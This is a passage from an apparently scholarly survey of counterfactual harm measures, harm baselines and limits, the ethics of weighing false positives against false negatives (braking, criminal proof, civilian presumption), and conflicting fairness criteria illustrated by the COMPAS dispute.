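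A harm of zero seems more useful to a planner choosing a manoeuvre, since a penalty for hitting the fence could make the car more likely to choose the worse crash. Counting Bob's injury as harm is better suited to a dispute after the event, because it still leaves room to argue about whether the manufacturer was justified.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

Simple comparisons can fail when something else would have caused the same damage. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone near a refugee camp and a camp of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. They would have died anyway, so the basic formula with "do not bomb" as the default gives zero harm, which is hard to accept. The causal definition counts the bombing as harm, as expected, because it holds fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody, and in that case the refugees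 would have survived without the bombing.

Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a second version of their formula, which counts only some of the routes by which an act affects a person. In their example, Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have done so. If the analyst ignores the effect of Alice's theft on Eve's behaviour, the theft counts as a harm. Beckers and colleagues object that nobody has given a principled rule for choosing the routes, which leaves analysts free to tailor the result.

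Richens and colleagues think this freedom is necessary. They compare two cases with the same causal structure. In one, a thief steals $1 and thereby prevents another thief from stealing $2. In the other, someone shoots a captive to prevent a death by torture. Many people would say that the thief harmed the victim but the shooter did not, and a formula based only on causal structure cannot give both answers. The rival definition could distinguish the cases only if the analyst gave them different default utilities.

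The causal definition also has a counterexample. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to attempt a rescue. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. If we hold fixed that this second sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so under the causal definition the officer harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues consider this wrong because nothing the officer did could have saved him, and their basic formula gives zero harm.

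Neither method works mechanically, then. The analyst has to decide which consequences of an act are relevant before calculating anything.

### The choice of baseline

Whether an act counts as harm can depend on the baseline it is compared with, even when everyone agrees on the facts. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a diner who leaves no tip. This plausibly harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

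The next table applies Richens and colleagues' basic formula to the earlier cases. The figures for patients follow from their model of the disease.

| What happened | Baseline | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| The car steered into the fence | The car does nothing | 0 |
| The car steered into the fence | The car alerts Bob, who avoids a crash | 0.5 |
| A patient died after treatment 2 | No treatment | 0.5 |
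| A patient died after treatment 2 | Treatment 1 | 0.8 |
| A patient died after treatment 2 | Treatment 2 | 0 |
| A patient died without treatment | No treatment | 0 |
| A patient died without treatment | Treatment 1 | 0.6 |

The last two rows could describe a passer-by with no duty to help and a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1. Both leave the patient untreated, but only the doctor's omission counts as harm. Whether causing a death is morally worse than allowing one is a separate question.

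Beckers and colleagues object to assigning treatment 2 zero harm. If guidelines recommend a drug and the patient has a fatal allergic reaction, the doctor has clearly harmed the patient, yet taking the guidelines as the default makes the harm zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and that using it does not imply moral approval. To determine whether the drug itself did harm, the analyst should compare it with no treatment. This answer works, but it means that a harm figure is meaningful only when reported with its baseline.

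Judging by Volvo's simulations, Uber's one-second delay in the Tempe crash probably did a great deal of harm compared with leaving the factory-fitted emergency brake on, though it did none compared with driving on without braking.

A human driver is a natural baseline for automated driving, but using it requires more than comparing crash rates. Suppose that human drivers would avoid a crash in 80% of a set of dangerous encounters and an automated system would avoid one in 90%. If the system fails only where a human would also have failed, it harms nobody relative to this baseline. If it fails only where a human would have succeeded, it harms people in 10% of encounters and saves them in 20%, even though the crash rates are the same in both cases.

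*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) explores this problem by simulating a person who automatically accepts an AI's recommendations. The AI was more accurate than the unaided person, so outcomes alone favoured using it. But when the calculation also weighed what would have happened without the AI, the overall value of using it was slightly negative. That value fell further as the person and the AI disagreed on more cases, even though the accuracy of each stayed the same.

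### What data can establish

No trial can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. If a share *p*₀ of patients survive without it and *p*₁ survive with it, the share who die with it but would have lived without it is between max(0, *p*₀ − *p*₁) and min(*p*₀, 1 − *p*₁). Trials of treatments 1 and 2 would both find 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it. These results are compatible with any harm from 0 to 20%, so they could not show which treatment is killing people. That information comes from the causal model, so the harm figure will be wrong if the model is wrong.

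Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, assume that treatment was as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics. They prove that analysts can then compare the expected losses of different policies only if the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on one potential outcome.

In one example, a judge can release, supervise or detain an arrestee. Detention harms the arrestee if release would have led to no crime, which depends only on the outcome under release. Release harms the public if it leads to a crime that supervision would have prevented. This depends on the same person's outcomes under both release and supervision, so data alone cannot determine this harm.

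With only two options, such as braking or not braking, any loss that passes this test ranks policies the same way as some ordinary loss based on actual outcomes. A harm measure that ranks them differently from every ordinary loss therefore needs further assumptions about what would have happened under the other option.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that people who observe an AI system's behaviour can only place the system's own estimate of the harm it does within a range, even if the system predicts the effects of its actions correctly.

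### Harm as a penalty

Richens and colleagues add harm to an objective by subtracting it from utility:

*V* = *U* − *λh*

*λ* sets how strongly the system avoids harm. At *λ* = 0, the system maximises ordinary utility. At *λ* = 1, with no treatment as the default, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Treatment 2 would have to save about 87% of patients instead of 80% to match treatment 1.

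The penalty was tested on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data. With a zero dose as the default, raising the penalty's weight *λ* from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. Near the top of the dose-response curve, a little more improvement came with much more harm, so a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% and lose only 2% of the expected improvement. The size of this gain depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses.

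Penalising harm is different from penalising risk. In another of their examples, an assistant manages an investment with an uncertain return. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that penalises variability never makes the trade, because it also tries to reduce market fluctuations that it did not cause. An assistant that penalises harm makes the trade if the penalty's weight, *λ*, is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, so a small weight may have no effect on the decision.

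Some statisticians doubt that preferences of this kind are rational. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) respond to an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil about two games of Russian roulette, with death rates of 1 in 6 and 1 in 7. A score gives the 1-in-6 game full credit when a player survives it but would have died in the other, and gives the 1-in-7 game half credit in the reverse case. If the results of the two games are independent, the 1-in-6 game scores 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the 1-in-7 game scores half of 1/6 × 6/7, or 3/42, so the score favours the more dangerous game.

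Koch and colleagues reply that the same preference can be reasonable in another setting with the same numbers. If cash bail prevents a new arrest in 1/7 of cases and causes a new arrest in 5/42 of cases, a judge might reasonably give more weight to the arrests it causes. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if they cover all of a person's possible outcomes, including those that did not occur. This proof answers the charge of incoherence, but the roulette example shows that a coherent preference can still be a bad one.

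In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) found a different problem when there are three options. In their hypothetical tuberculosis example, doctors switch treatments if at least as many patients would gain as would lose. Under this rule, they would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and from strong antibiotics to weak ones. But weak antibiotics leave between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off than no treatment would.

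The ranking is circular because the baseline changes with each comparison and the rule ignores the size of each gain or loss. With one fixed baseline, the penalised utility *V* gives each treatment a single score, so the ranking cannot be circular. It could still become circular if doctors updated the baseline whenever standard care changed.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to define harm as a fall in average utility compared with standard care, which trials can measure. This definition avoids the circularity, but it does not distinguish between treatments 1 and 2.

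### Harm as a limit

A designer can also set a limit on harm instead of penalizing it in the objective. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) does this for a decision aid that gives an expert a shortlist of possible answers and requires the expert to choose from it. Shortlists can improve average accuracy, but if the right answer is missing, an expert who would have found it alone will get the case wrong.

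The user sets a limit *α* on how often the aid causes an expert to get a case wrong that they would have got right without it. The designers collect experts' unaided answers to *n* cases. For each possible setting of the aid, they count the number of cases, *m*, in which the expert was right but the aid's shortlist would have left out the right answer. They allow a setting only if (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*. With 499 cases and a limit of 1%, *m* can be at most 4. The designers can check the limit before anyone uses the aid and is exposed to possible harm from it.

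The method assumes that if a shortlist contains the right answer, removing wrong answers from it never causes an expert to miss the right one. No experiment can verify this for individual decisions. A weaker assumption about average success is testable, but it gives only a range for the harm, often a wide one.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on noisy photographs with 16 possible labels, which people classified correctly about 77% of the time without help. Every setting that shortened the lists caused some harm. The most accurate settings exceeded a 1% limit on harm, so staying within the limit reduced accuracy. The same trade-off appeared in data from 2,751 people who used such an aid. The limit applies to average harm and treats all mistakes as equally bad, so the harm could still fall mainly on one group or include the most serious errors.

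Later work gives the person a larger role. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the person draws up the shortlist and the AI refines it. The method measures harm by the quality of the refined list instead of the person's final answer. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends the approach to repeated exchanges and lets users set separate limits on harm and on the AI's failures to add what the person missed. In a crowdsourcing experiment, a stricter limit on these failures led people to recover the right answer more often. The method did not need a model of how much each person trusted the AI.

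## Which errors count as worse, and why

Once someone has chosen a cost ratio, they can calculate the threshold from it, but the calculation doesn't help them choose the ratio. The administrators in Philadelphia chose 10:1 using their own judgement, and the 20:1 used above for braking was an assumption. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about whether some kinds of error are worse than others. Their arguments sometimes support opposite conclusions, and several need changes before they apply to a machine.

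### If only the size of the harm matters

Consequentialists judge an act or a rule by its results. On this view no kind of error is worse in itself, so a cost ratio has to come from the harm each error is likely to do. The false brake described earlier carried a risk of 0.05. If a car that fails to brake hits the pedestrian half the time, and the harm is 40 at main-road speeds, the risk of failing to brake is 20. The ratio is then 400:1, and the car should brake when the chance of a pedestrian reaches about 0.25%. In a car park, where the collision might do a harm of only 2, the ratio is 20:1 and the threshold is almost 5%, if false brakes are as risky there.

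False braking can also cause harm beyond the immediate crash. Owners who tire of false stops may switch automatic braking off where the law lets them, and their cars will then hit pedestrians whom the brake would have saved. A consequentialist has to count those collisions among the harms of false braking. Each such effect changes the ratio of harm between false and missed braking, and most of these effects are hard to measure.

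Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, argues that no computation can find the best weights for false positives and false negatives, and that leaving the software's equal weights in place is itself a value judgement. Most justice systems never make that judgement openly. One validation study of a youth assessment tool in Hennepin County, Minnesota, doesn't mention false positives or false negatives.

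Critics of consequentialism think that judging errors only by their consequences leaves out facts that matter morally, such as who caused the harm and whether the victim had agreed to the risk.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Harming someone usually seems harder to justify than failing to prevent the same harm. Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* gives the example of Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches a hospital in time. In one version, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can get past only by pushing it down a slope onto a trapped man. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards the man, and Bob could save him by stopping his car in its path. Intuitively, Bob may not push the boulder but may drive on, although in both versions the man dies if Bob reaches the hospital in time and Bob dies if he doesn't.

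Applying this to braking means deciding which error does harm and which merely allows it. Woollard argues that driving on into a pedestrian does harm, even though it looks like an omission because the car does nothing new. In Woollard's example, a driverless car is taking a dying passenger to hospital along a narrow road, and a pedestrian is stuck in the way. If the car stops, the passenger will die. It should still stop, and the simplest explanation is that driving on would count as doing harm. People already think of ordinary cars this way. If a driver freezes while the car skids into someone, the driver has still hit that person.

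A self-driving system does harm when it hits a pedestrian it failed to detect. It also does harm when it brakes for nothing and the car behind runs into it, although a driver who was following too closely shares the blame. The distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore gives little reason to prefer either error. For an emergency brake in a car with a human driver, the distinction does favour holding back. If the brake fails to act, the driver hits the pedestrian and the brake only allows it, but if the brake acts on an empty road, it causes any harm that follows. In Tempe, Uber's system held back its brakes as though it were a backup for the operator, but it was driving the car.

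All this assumes that a machine can do harm in the relevant sense. A rainstorm that drenches someone violates nobody's rights, and some philosophers Woollard discusses consider autonomous machines more like natural disasters than people. Woollard replies that this classification may rest partly on convention. People came to treat a car as an extension of its driver, and they can decide to hold driverless cars to the same constraint.

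Failing to prevent harm is also harder to excuse for an empty driverless car than for a human driver. Bob may drive past the trapped man because his life and body are his own, and he is morally required to sacrifice only so much for others. That excuse doesn't apply to an empty car. Woollard thinks regulators could reasonably require empty cars to prevent deaths whenever possible, as long as the law is settled and the engineering isn't too difficult.

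Some philosophers reject the distinction between doing and allowing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two cases James Rachels published in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Rachels thought Smith no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Warren Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how much justification an act needs. The police need less justification than other citizens to enter a home uninvited, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by anyone else. Quinn's reading is the relevant one for a threshold, which sets how much evidence justifies acting.

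Another objection is that an injured person is no better off if the car failed to prevent the injury rather than caused it. People who didn't know whether they would be the pedestrian or the driver behind might therefore agree to whatever rule minimises total harm. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, show how this contractarian reasoning, which derives rules from what people would agree to, leads to a rule of minimising harm, but they reject that rule because it ignores people's rights against interference and their differing claims. Woollard's account suggests that victims should care about those rights because a person's body is not really their own if others may damage it whenever that would lower the total harm.

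Defenders of the distinction rarely quantify its weight. Walen (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, thinks it carries only slight weight in decisions like these, partly because most people accept diverting a danger from a larger group onto a smaller one, as when a bystander turns a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Frances Kamm points out that the bystander should not turn it from five people onto five others, so the distinction at least breaks ties.

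How much more doing harm counts than allowing it greatly affects when an emergency brake should engage. Suppose a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false brake. If doing and allowing harm count equally, the system should brake when the probability that braking is needed exceeds 4.8%. If doing harm counts for 10% more, this threshold rises to 5.2%, and if it counts for ten times as much, the threshold rises to 33%. But a factor of ten would also make it wrong to turn the trolley, since causing one death would then be worse than allowing five. Anyone who wants the higher threshold has to explain why the trolley is an exception or accept that the bystander should do nothing.

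### Blackstone's ratio

The best-known ratio between two errors comes from criminal law. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person (a false positive) is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold rule requires a probability of guilt of at least 10/11, or about 91%, to convict. That is close to what lawyers usually understand by "beyond a reasonable doubt".

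Others have preferred very different numbers. Walen notes that Otto von Bismarck reportedly reversed Blackstone's ratio, which would put the threshold at 9%. The twelfth-century philosopher Maimonides preferred acquitting a thousand guilty people to executing one innocent person, which gives a threshold of 99.9%. Volokh (1997) explains in *n Guilty Men* that Maimonides feared that once judges could execute on less than certainty, the standard would slip until they convicted as they pleased. Johnson (2016), in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, adds that nobody defends exactly ten. The maxim stands for a general preference for false acquittals. According to surveys in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, most Americans don't share that preference.

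In *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, Epps (2015) links the rise of the Blackstone principle to a time when death was the only penalty for many crimes. The usual defence of the principle today is that a false conviction does more harm than a false acquittal. Epps objects that this compares the errors one case at a time. If easier acquittals lead to more crime, there will be more trials and more chances to convict innocent people. Epps concedes that the size of this effect is uncertain. In *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*, a reply to Johnson, Epps also accepts that anyone trying to disrupt settled thinking bears a heavy burden.

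In *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, Laudan (2018) quantifies the harm that wrongly freed people do to later victims. He assumes that a guilty serial offender who goes free commits 1.2 further serious crimes in the time he would otherwise have spent in prison, so a false acquittal does 1.2 units of harm. A false conviction does 2.2 units, 1 to the innocent prisoner and 1.2 through the crimes of the real culprit, who is still at large. The standard of proof for serial offenders is then 2.2/(2.2 + 1.2), or 65%. First-time offenders reoffend about a third as often, so Laudan lowers the harm of a false acquittal to 0.4 and gets a standard of 85%.

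Part of the 2.2 assigned to a false conviction is doubtful. The real culprit is free whether the court convicts or acquits the innocent defendant, so the culprit's crimes count against the conviction only if an acquittal would have led the police to the culprit. If it never would, a false conviction has a weight of 1 and the threshold for serial offenders falls to 45%. Courts could then convict people who were probably innocent. Walen finds that calculations of this kind can produce thresholds well below 50%, and concludes that punishment has then become a pretext for locking up people who might be dangerous.

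Walen (2017), in *The Law's Flaws*, reviews an earlier book in which Laudan argued that a slightly higher standard of proof would be a disaster. Laudan calculated that sparing 1,000 innocent defendants would free 40,000 guilty ones, who would commit 48,000 crimes. He used the ratio of guilty to innocent people among everyone convicted, but a higher standard would change the outcome only in the weakest of those cases. If courts now convict at 90% and judge the probabilities accurately, the cases just above that threshold contain nine guilty defendants for each innocent one. Sparing 1,000 innocent people would then free about 9,000 guilty ones, who would commit about 10,800 crimes. On Laudan's other assumptions, the harm from those crimes would still be about five times the harm avoided.

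Findley (2018) disputes those assumptions in *Reducing Error in the Criminal Justice System*. Laudan treats a wrongful conviction and a violent crime as equal harms, but murder and rape made up only 6% of the violent crimes in his data. Findley thinks most people would rather be the victim of any but the most serious crimes than go to prison for something they hadn't done. If a wrongful conviction harms the prisoner as much as five violent crimes harm their victims, Laudan's formula gives 84% for serial offenders instead of 65%.

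Findley also argues that the harm to an innocent prisoner is certain, whereas any particular defendant who goes free may never offend again. This point is weaker because across thousands of acquittals some further crimes are practically certain, even if nobody can predict who will commit them. Findley's worry about individual justice is harder to answer: if a group seemed dangerous enough, Laudan's method would require its members to prove their innocence.

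Walen argues that punishment presupposes guilt, so a court may not count the benefits of deterring crime or confining dangerous people until it has established guilt. In setting the standard of proof, it may weigh only the value of giving guilty people the punishment they deserve against the harm of punishing innocent people. Walen thinks this comparison strongly favours the innocent, though not absolutely, and supports something like the present standard. The argument depends on the premise that deserved punishment is good in itself, which utilitarians reject because they count only welfare.

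If Walen is right, Blackstone's ratio depends on the nature of punishment and doesn't carry over to machines in general. A car that brakes, for example, isn't punishing anyone. Even within criminal justice, the Philadelphia forecast reversed the ratio, treating a false negative as ten times worse than a false positive, because the people it flagged received closer supervision and more services. Russell likewise notes that a false positive does less harm when it leads to mentoring than to detention.

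### Passengers and bystanders

A passenger, unlike a pedestrian crossing the road, chose the ride and benefits from it. Antti Kauppinen, whose argument Woollard discusses, starts from an ordinary car heading towards a bystander. He argues that someone who could redirect the car should do so, even if that kills the driver, because the driver created the danger. He holds that users of driverless cars are responsible in the same way, so the cars should shift risk from outsiders to users.

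Woollard agrees that responsibility for a risk matters but suspects that the case of the ordinary car is persuasive partly because the driver would be killing the bystander. A passenger who typed in an address and fell asleep would less obviously be killing the bystander. Some passengers are children, and others have no other way to travel. Few could say what weights the car uses, so they hardly consent to those weights by agreeing to ride.

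Consent also has a limited effect on the braking threshold, because it reduces the weight of only some of the harm. Suppose that a missed pedestrian causes 20 units of harm and a false brake causes 1, with 0.6 falling on the car's own passengers and 0.4 on people in the car behind. If harm to passengers counts for half as much because they chose the ride, the false brake counts as 0.7 units and the threshold drops from 4.8% to 3.4%. Harm to the people in the car behind still counts in full because, although they chose to travel by road, they didn't choose that car or its software.

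A strict requirement of consent would make driving impossible, since every trip exposes strangers to some risk. In 2003 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a weaker test, under which exposing people to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Someone who never rides in cars but walks beside them every day gains from automated driving mainly if it makes walking safer, so a lower rate of missed pedestrians would compensate them for the risk but a smoother ride would not. The test is vague about what makes a system fair, including whether a fair system may expose some groups to more errors than others.

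### Small harms to many people

Most false brakes only jolt people. If each jolt is slightly bad and harms simply add up, then enough jolts are worse than a death. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. In a 1998 book, T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuers could free him at once only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thought they should, however many people were watching.

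Limited aggregation is meant to keep this verdict while still allowing some harms to be added together. In the version Alex Voorhoeve defended in 2014, many smaller harms can outweigh a larger one only if each is serious enough to be relevant when compared with it. For example, many people each losing a leg might outweigh one death, but no number of jolts could.

DataEthics' *Error handling in AI Healthcare Systems* gives a different answer. It compares the patient harmed by a missed alarm with the many people who worry or have needless tests because of false alarms, and recommends prioritarianism, Derek Parfit's view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. This gives the patient extra weight, but if that weight is finite, enough false alarms will still outweigh the harm to that patient.

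Speed limits are a difficult case for anyone who refuses to add up small harms. Alastair Norcross argued in 1997 that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people find a higher one acceptable for convenience. A common reply is to compare each person's convenience with the tiny extra risk that person faces, instead of comparing everyone's convenience with a death.

If jolts to passengers could never count against a death, a car would have to brake at any chance of a pedestrian, however small, and would never get anywhere. Reducing the pedestrian's claim in proportion to the probability of death solves this problem, because a one-in-a-million chance of death may be no worse than a jolt. But a fleet of cars repeats the decision, and over ten million encounters at those odds, about ten people die so that everyone else can avoid a jolt. Limited aggregation was supposed to rule out that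 exchange. Philosophers disagree about whether to judge the decision by the chances beforehand or by the deaths afterwards.

The dilemma is less pure in practice because some false brakes cause serious crashes. If one in 100,000 led to a death, a million false brakes would cause about ten deaths, and under every theory those deaths would count against the pedestrians saved. A designer who scored false brakes only by passenger comfort would leave these deaths out.

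Small harms are also easy to ignore for practical reasons. Russell observes that justice officials sometimes have an incentive to intervene too much. The harms of over-intervention fall separately on many individuals, while the whole community feels a serious crime by someone the system left alone.

### The presumption of civilian status

The law of war treats attacking a civilian mistaken for a fighter (a false positive) as worse than sparing a fighter (a false negative), before anyone estimates the harm in a particular case. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but in 2023 its Department of Defense added a similar presumption to its law-of-war manual.

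The treaty sets no numerical threshold for how probable it must be that a target is a fighter. Read literally, it forbids an attack if there is any doubt, so an automated weapon would need a probability of 100%, which no sensor can provide. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only where substantial doubt remains and does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. On that reading, someone still has to choose a threshold well above 50% but below 100%. A threshold of 91% would treat killing a civilian as ten times as bad as sparing a fighter, and a threshold of 99% as 99 times as bad.

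Precision depends on the base rate, so a detector that does well in tests may still fall far short of the precision required for an attack. If 100 of 10,000 people are fighters, and a system flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians, it flags 90 fighters and 99 civilians. A flag alone could not justify an attack, because more than half of the people flagged are civilians.

The presumption also applies when the system has no reliable probability to compare with a threshold. If a camera fails, or a person looks unlike anything in the training data, the system must not fire. A designer who made the system label every person "fighter" or "civilian", whichever scored higher, would be ignoring the rule.

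Under an ordinary cost calculation, the threshold for attacking would fall as the target became more valuable. The presumption is more naturally read as blocking this, because the value of killing an enemy commander is not evidence that a particular man is the commander. This reading resembles Walen's account of punishment, in which the benefits count only after a court has established guilt. The treaty's proportionality rule separately covers expected harm to bystanders near a lawful target.

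Waiting for better evidence, however, can get soldiers killed. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines can wait because they don't need to protect themselves, much as Woollard's empty car has no occupants to protect. His argument holds for an unmanned vehicle on its own, but not for one that is guarding a convoy.

### Inductive risk

In philosophy of science, inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when accepting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure scientists need to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, so accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgement. Silk (2021), in *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?*, applies the idea to machine learning, drawing on work by Koray Karaca. Developers make a value judgement when they decide whether to weight some training errors more heavily than others, and adopters make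 another when they decide that the model is good enough to use.

In a classic 1956 reply, Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. A designer could do the same by building a system that reports a 30% chance of disease and lets the doctor choose the threshold. This suits medical software that people use for different purposes. A doctor worried about missing a dangerous disease may want a low threshold, while a researcher who needs a clean set of confirmed cases may want a high one.

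Rudner had anticipated the reply. He pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, which could also be wrong. Heather Douglas added in 2000 that value judgements enter even earlier, when scientists describe their data. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists had to decide whether borderline slides of rat liver showed tumours, and those decisions affected every later estimate of the danger.

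Software makes similar decisions that its users may not see. A program may measure the volume of blood in a heart by counting the pixels in a scan that are lighter than a certain grey. Noise blurs the edge between blood and muscle, so no single cut-off is correct. A different cut-off would change the measured volume and perhaps the diagnosis of a borderline patient. The doctor sees a finished image and may not know that anyone chose a cut-off.

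Jeffrey's proposal has a further problem when a system has to act at once. A car that is half a second from a collision can't report a probability and wait for instructions. Uber's action suppression in Tempe came close to doing that, since it relied on an operator who got no alert. But designers can estimate the probabilities themselves and leave the value judgement to someone else, who sets the cost ratio before the car goes on sale. The car's owner would be less suited to that judgement than a doctor is to a medical one, because a doctor acts for the patient who bears the risk, while the owner would be choosing partly for pedestrians.

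The separation is also incomplete, because engineering choices determine which dangers the system estimates. The brake that Hiratsuka and colleagues built monitored only a narrow strip of road, so a regulator could have set a cost ratio of 20:1, or even 1,000:1, without making any difference to a pedestrian outside that strip.

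## Error rates across groups and whether equal rates are fair

Even when people agree on a cost ratio, a system's errors can fall unevenly on different groups of people. Computer scientists have proposed many tests for this, most of which require some error rate to be the same for every group. Usually no system can pass all of the best-known tests at once, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about which of them, if any, measure fairness.

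### What each criterion promises

Suppose a system flags the people it predicts to have some condition, such as a disease or a future arrest. Six criteria for comparing groups come up most often.

| Criterion | What must be the same for each group | What it promises, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | The share of people without the condition whom the system flags | To people without the condition: those in your group are wrongly flagged no more often than those in others |
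| Equal false negative rates | The share of people with the condition whom the system misses | To people with the condition: those in your group are missed no more often than those in others |
| Equalised odds | Both of these rates | Both promises together |
| Equal precision, or predictive parity | The share of flagged people who have the condition | To whoever acts on a flag: it is equally reliable for every group |
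| Calibration within groups | The share of people with a given score who have the condition, which must also match the score | To whoever reads a score: 30% means 30% in every group |
| Cost-ratio parity | The number of false positives that count as being as bad as one false negative | To everyone scored: the system weighs errors about you as it weighs errors about others |

Calibrated scores do not guarantee equal precision. If a system flags everyone who scores above 50%, the people it flags in one group might all score 90%, while those in another all score 60%. Its precision is then 90% for one group and 60% for the other, even though every score is accurate.

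Unlike the other criteria, which concern the results of decisions, cost-ratio parity concerns the weights behind them. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments* (Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2021) describes the cost ratio as a policy choice.

### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict follows from counting. In a group of *N* people with base rate *b*, *bN* people have the condition and the system correctly flags *bN*(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If its precision, PPV, is 0.8, one flag in five is wrong, so there is one false flag for every four correct ones. In general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for each correct one. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − *b*)*N* people without the condition gives the false positive rate:

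FPR = [*b*/(1 − *b*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to show that a system with equal precision across groups cannot also have equal rates of both errors if the base rates differ. For example, a system might have a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 50% and 20%.

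| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People without the condition | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the system flags the same share of people with the condition in each. But someone without the condition is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

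Equalizing the false positive rates changes either precision or the share of cases missed. If the system wrongly flagged 5% of the people in group A who don't have the condition and still missed 20% of those who do, its precision there would rise to 94%, so a flagged person in A would be more likely to have the condition than a flagged person in B. Keeping precision at 80% and the false positive rate at 5% in both groups would require missing 80% of the people in group A who have the condition.

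The equation also shows that all three quantities can match if the groups have the same base rate. They can also match if precision is 100%, because the system then makes no false positives in either group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They asked for calibration within groups, and for the average score to be the same across groups both among people with the condition and among people without it. Call these two averages *y* and *x*. In a calibrated group the scores add up to the number of people with the condition, so *by* + (1 − *b*)*x* = *b*, which rearranges to

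*x*/(1 − *y*) = *b*/(1 − *b*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *b* must also be the same. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 0, *y* is 1, and the left-hand side is undefined. Requiring only near-equality helps little, because a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

### The COMPAS dispute

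The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a program that the American company Northpointe sold for use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending and does not use race as an input. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared its scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida, and counted a score of 5 or more as high risk. Among defendants with no new arrest, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had a high score. Among those with a new arrest, 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a low score. ProPublica called the program biased against black people.

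Northpointe answered that a high score was about as reliable for black defendants as for white ones, and other researchers found the scores roughly calibrated. Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova gives base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Combined with ProPublica's error rates, these imply a precision of about 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. With equal precision and miss rates, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. It was actually 1.9 times as high, mainly because COMPAS also identified a larger share of the black defendants who had a new arrest than of the white defendants who did.

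Chouldechova also shows that if a high score leads to a harsher penalty, the average penalty for defendants who would not have had a new arrest differs between the groups by the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high score added 12 months in custody, such black defendants would spend an average of 2.6 months longer in custody than their white counterparts. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but the gap in error rates remained large when Chouldechova raised it to 7.

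### Long's defence of a single threshold

ProPublica and Northpointe each treated their own measure as a measure of fairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal false positive rates do not measure fairness. On this view, a procedure that exposes people to the risk of error is fair if it gives their interests the right weight, which it does through its decision threshold.

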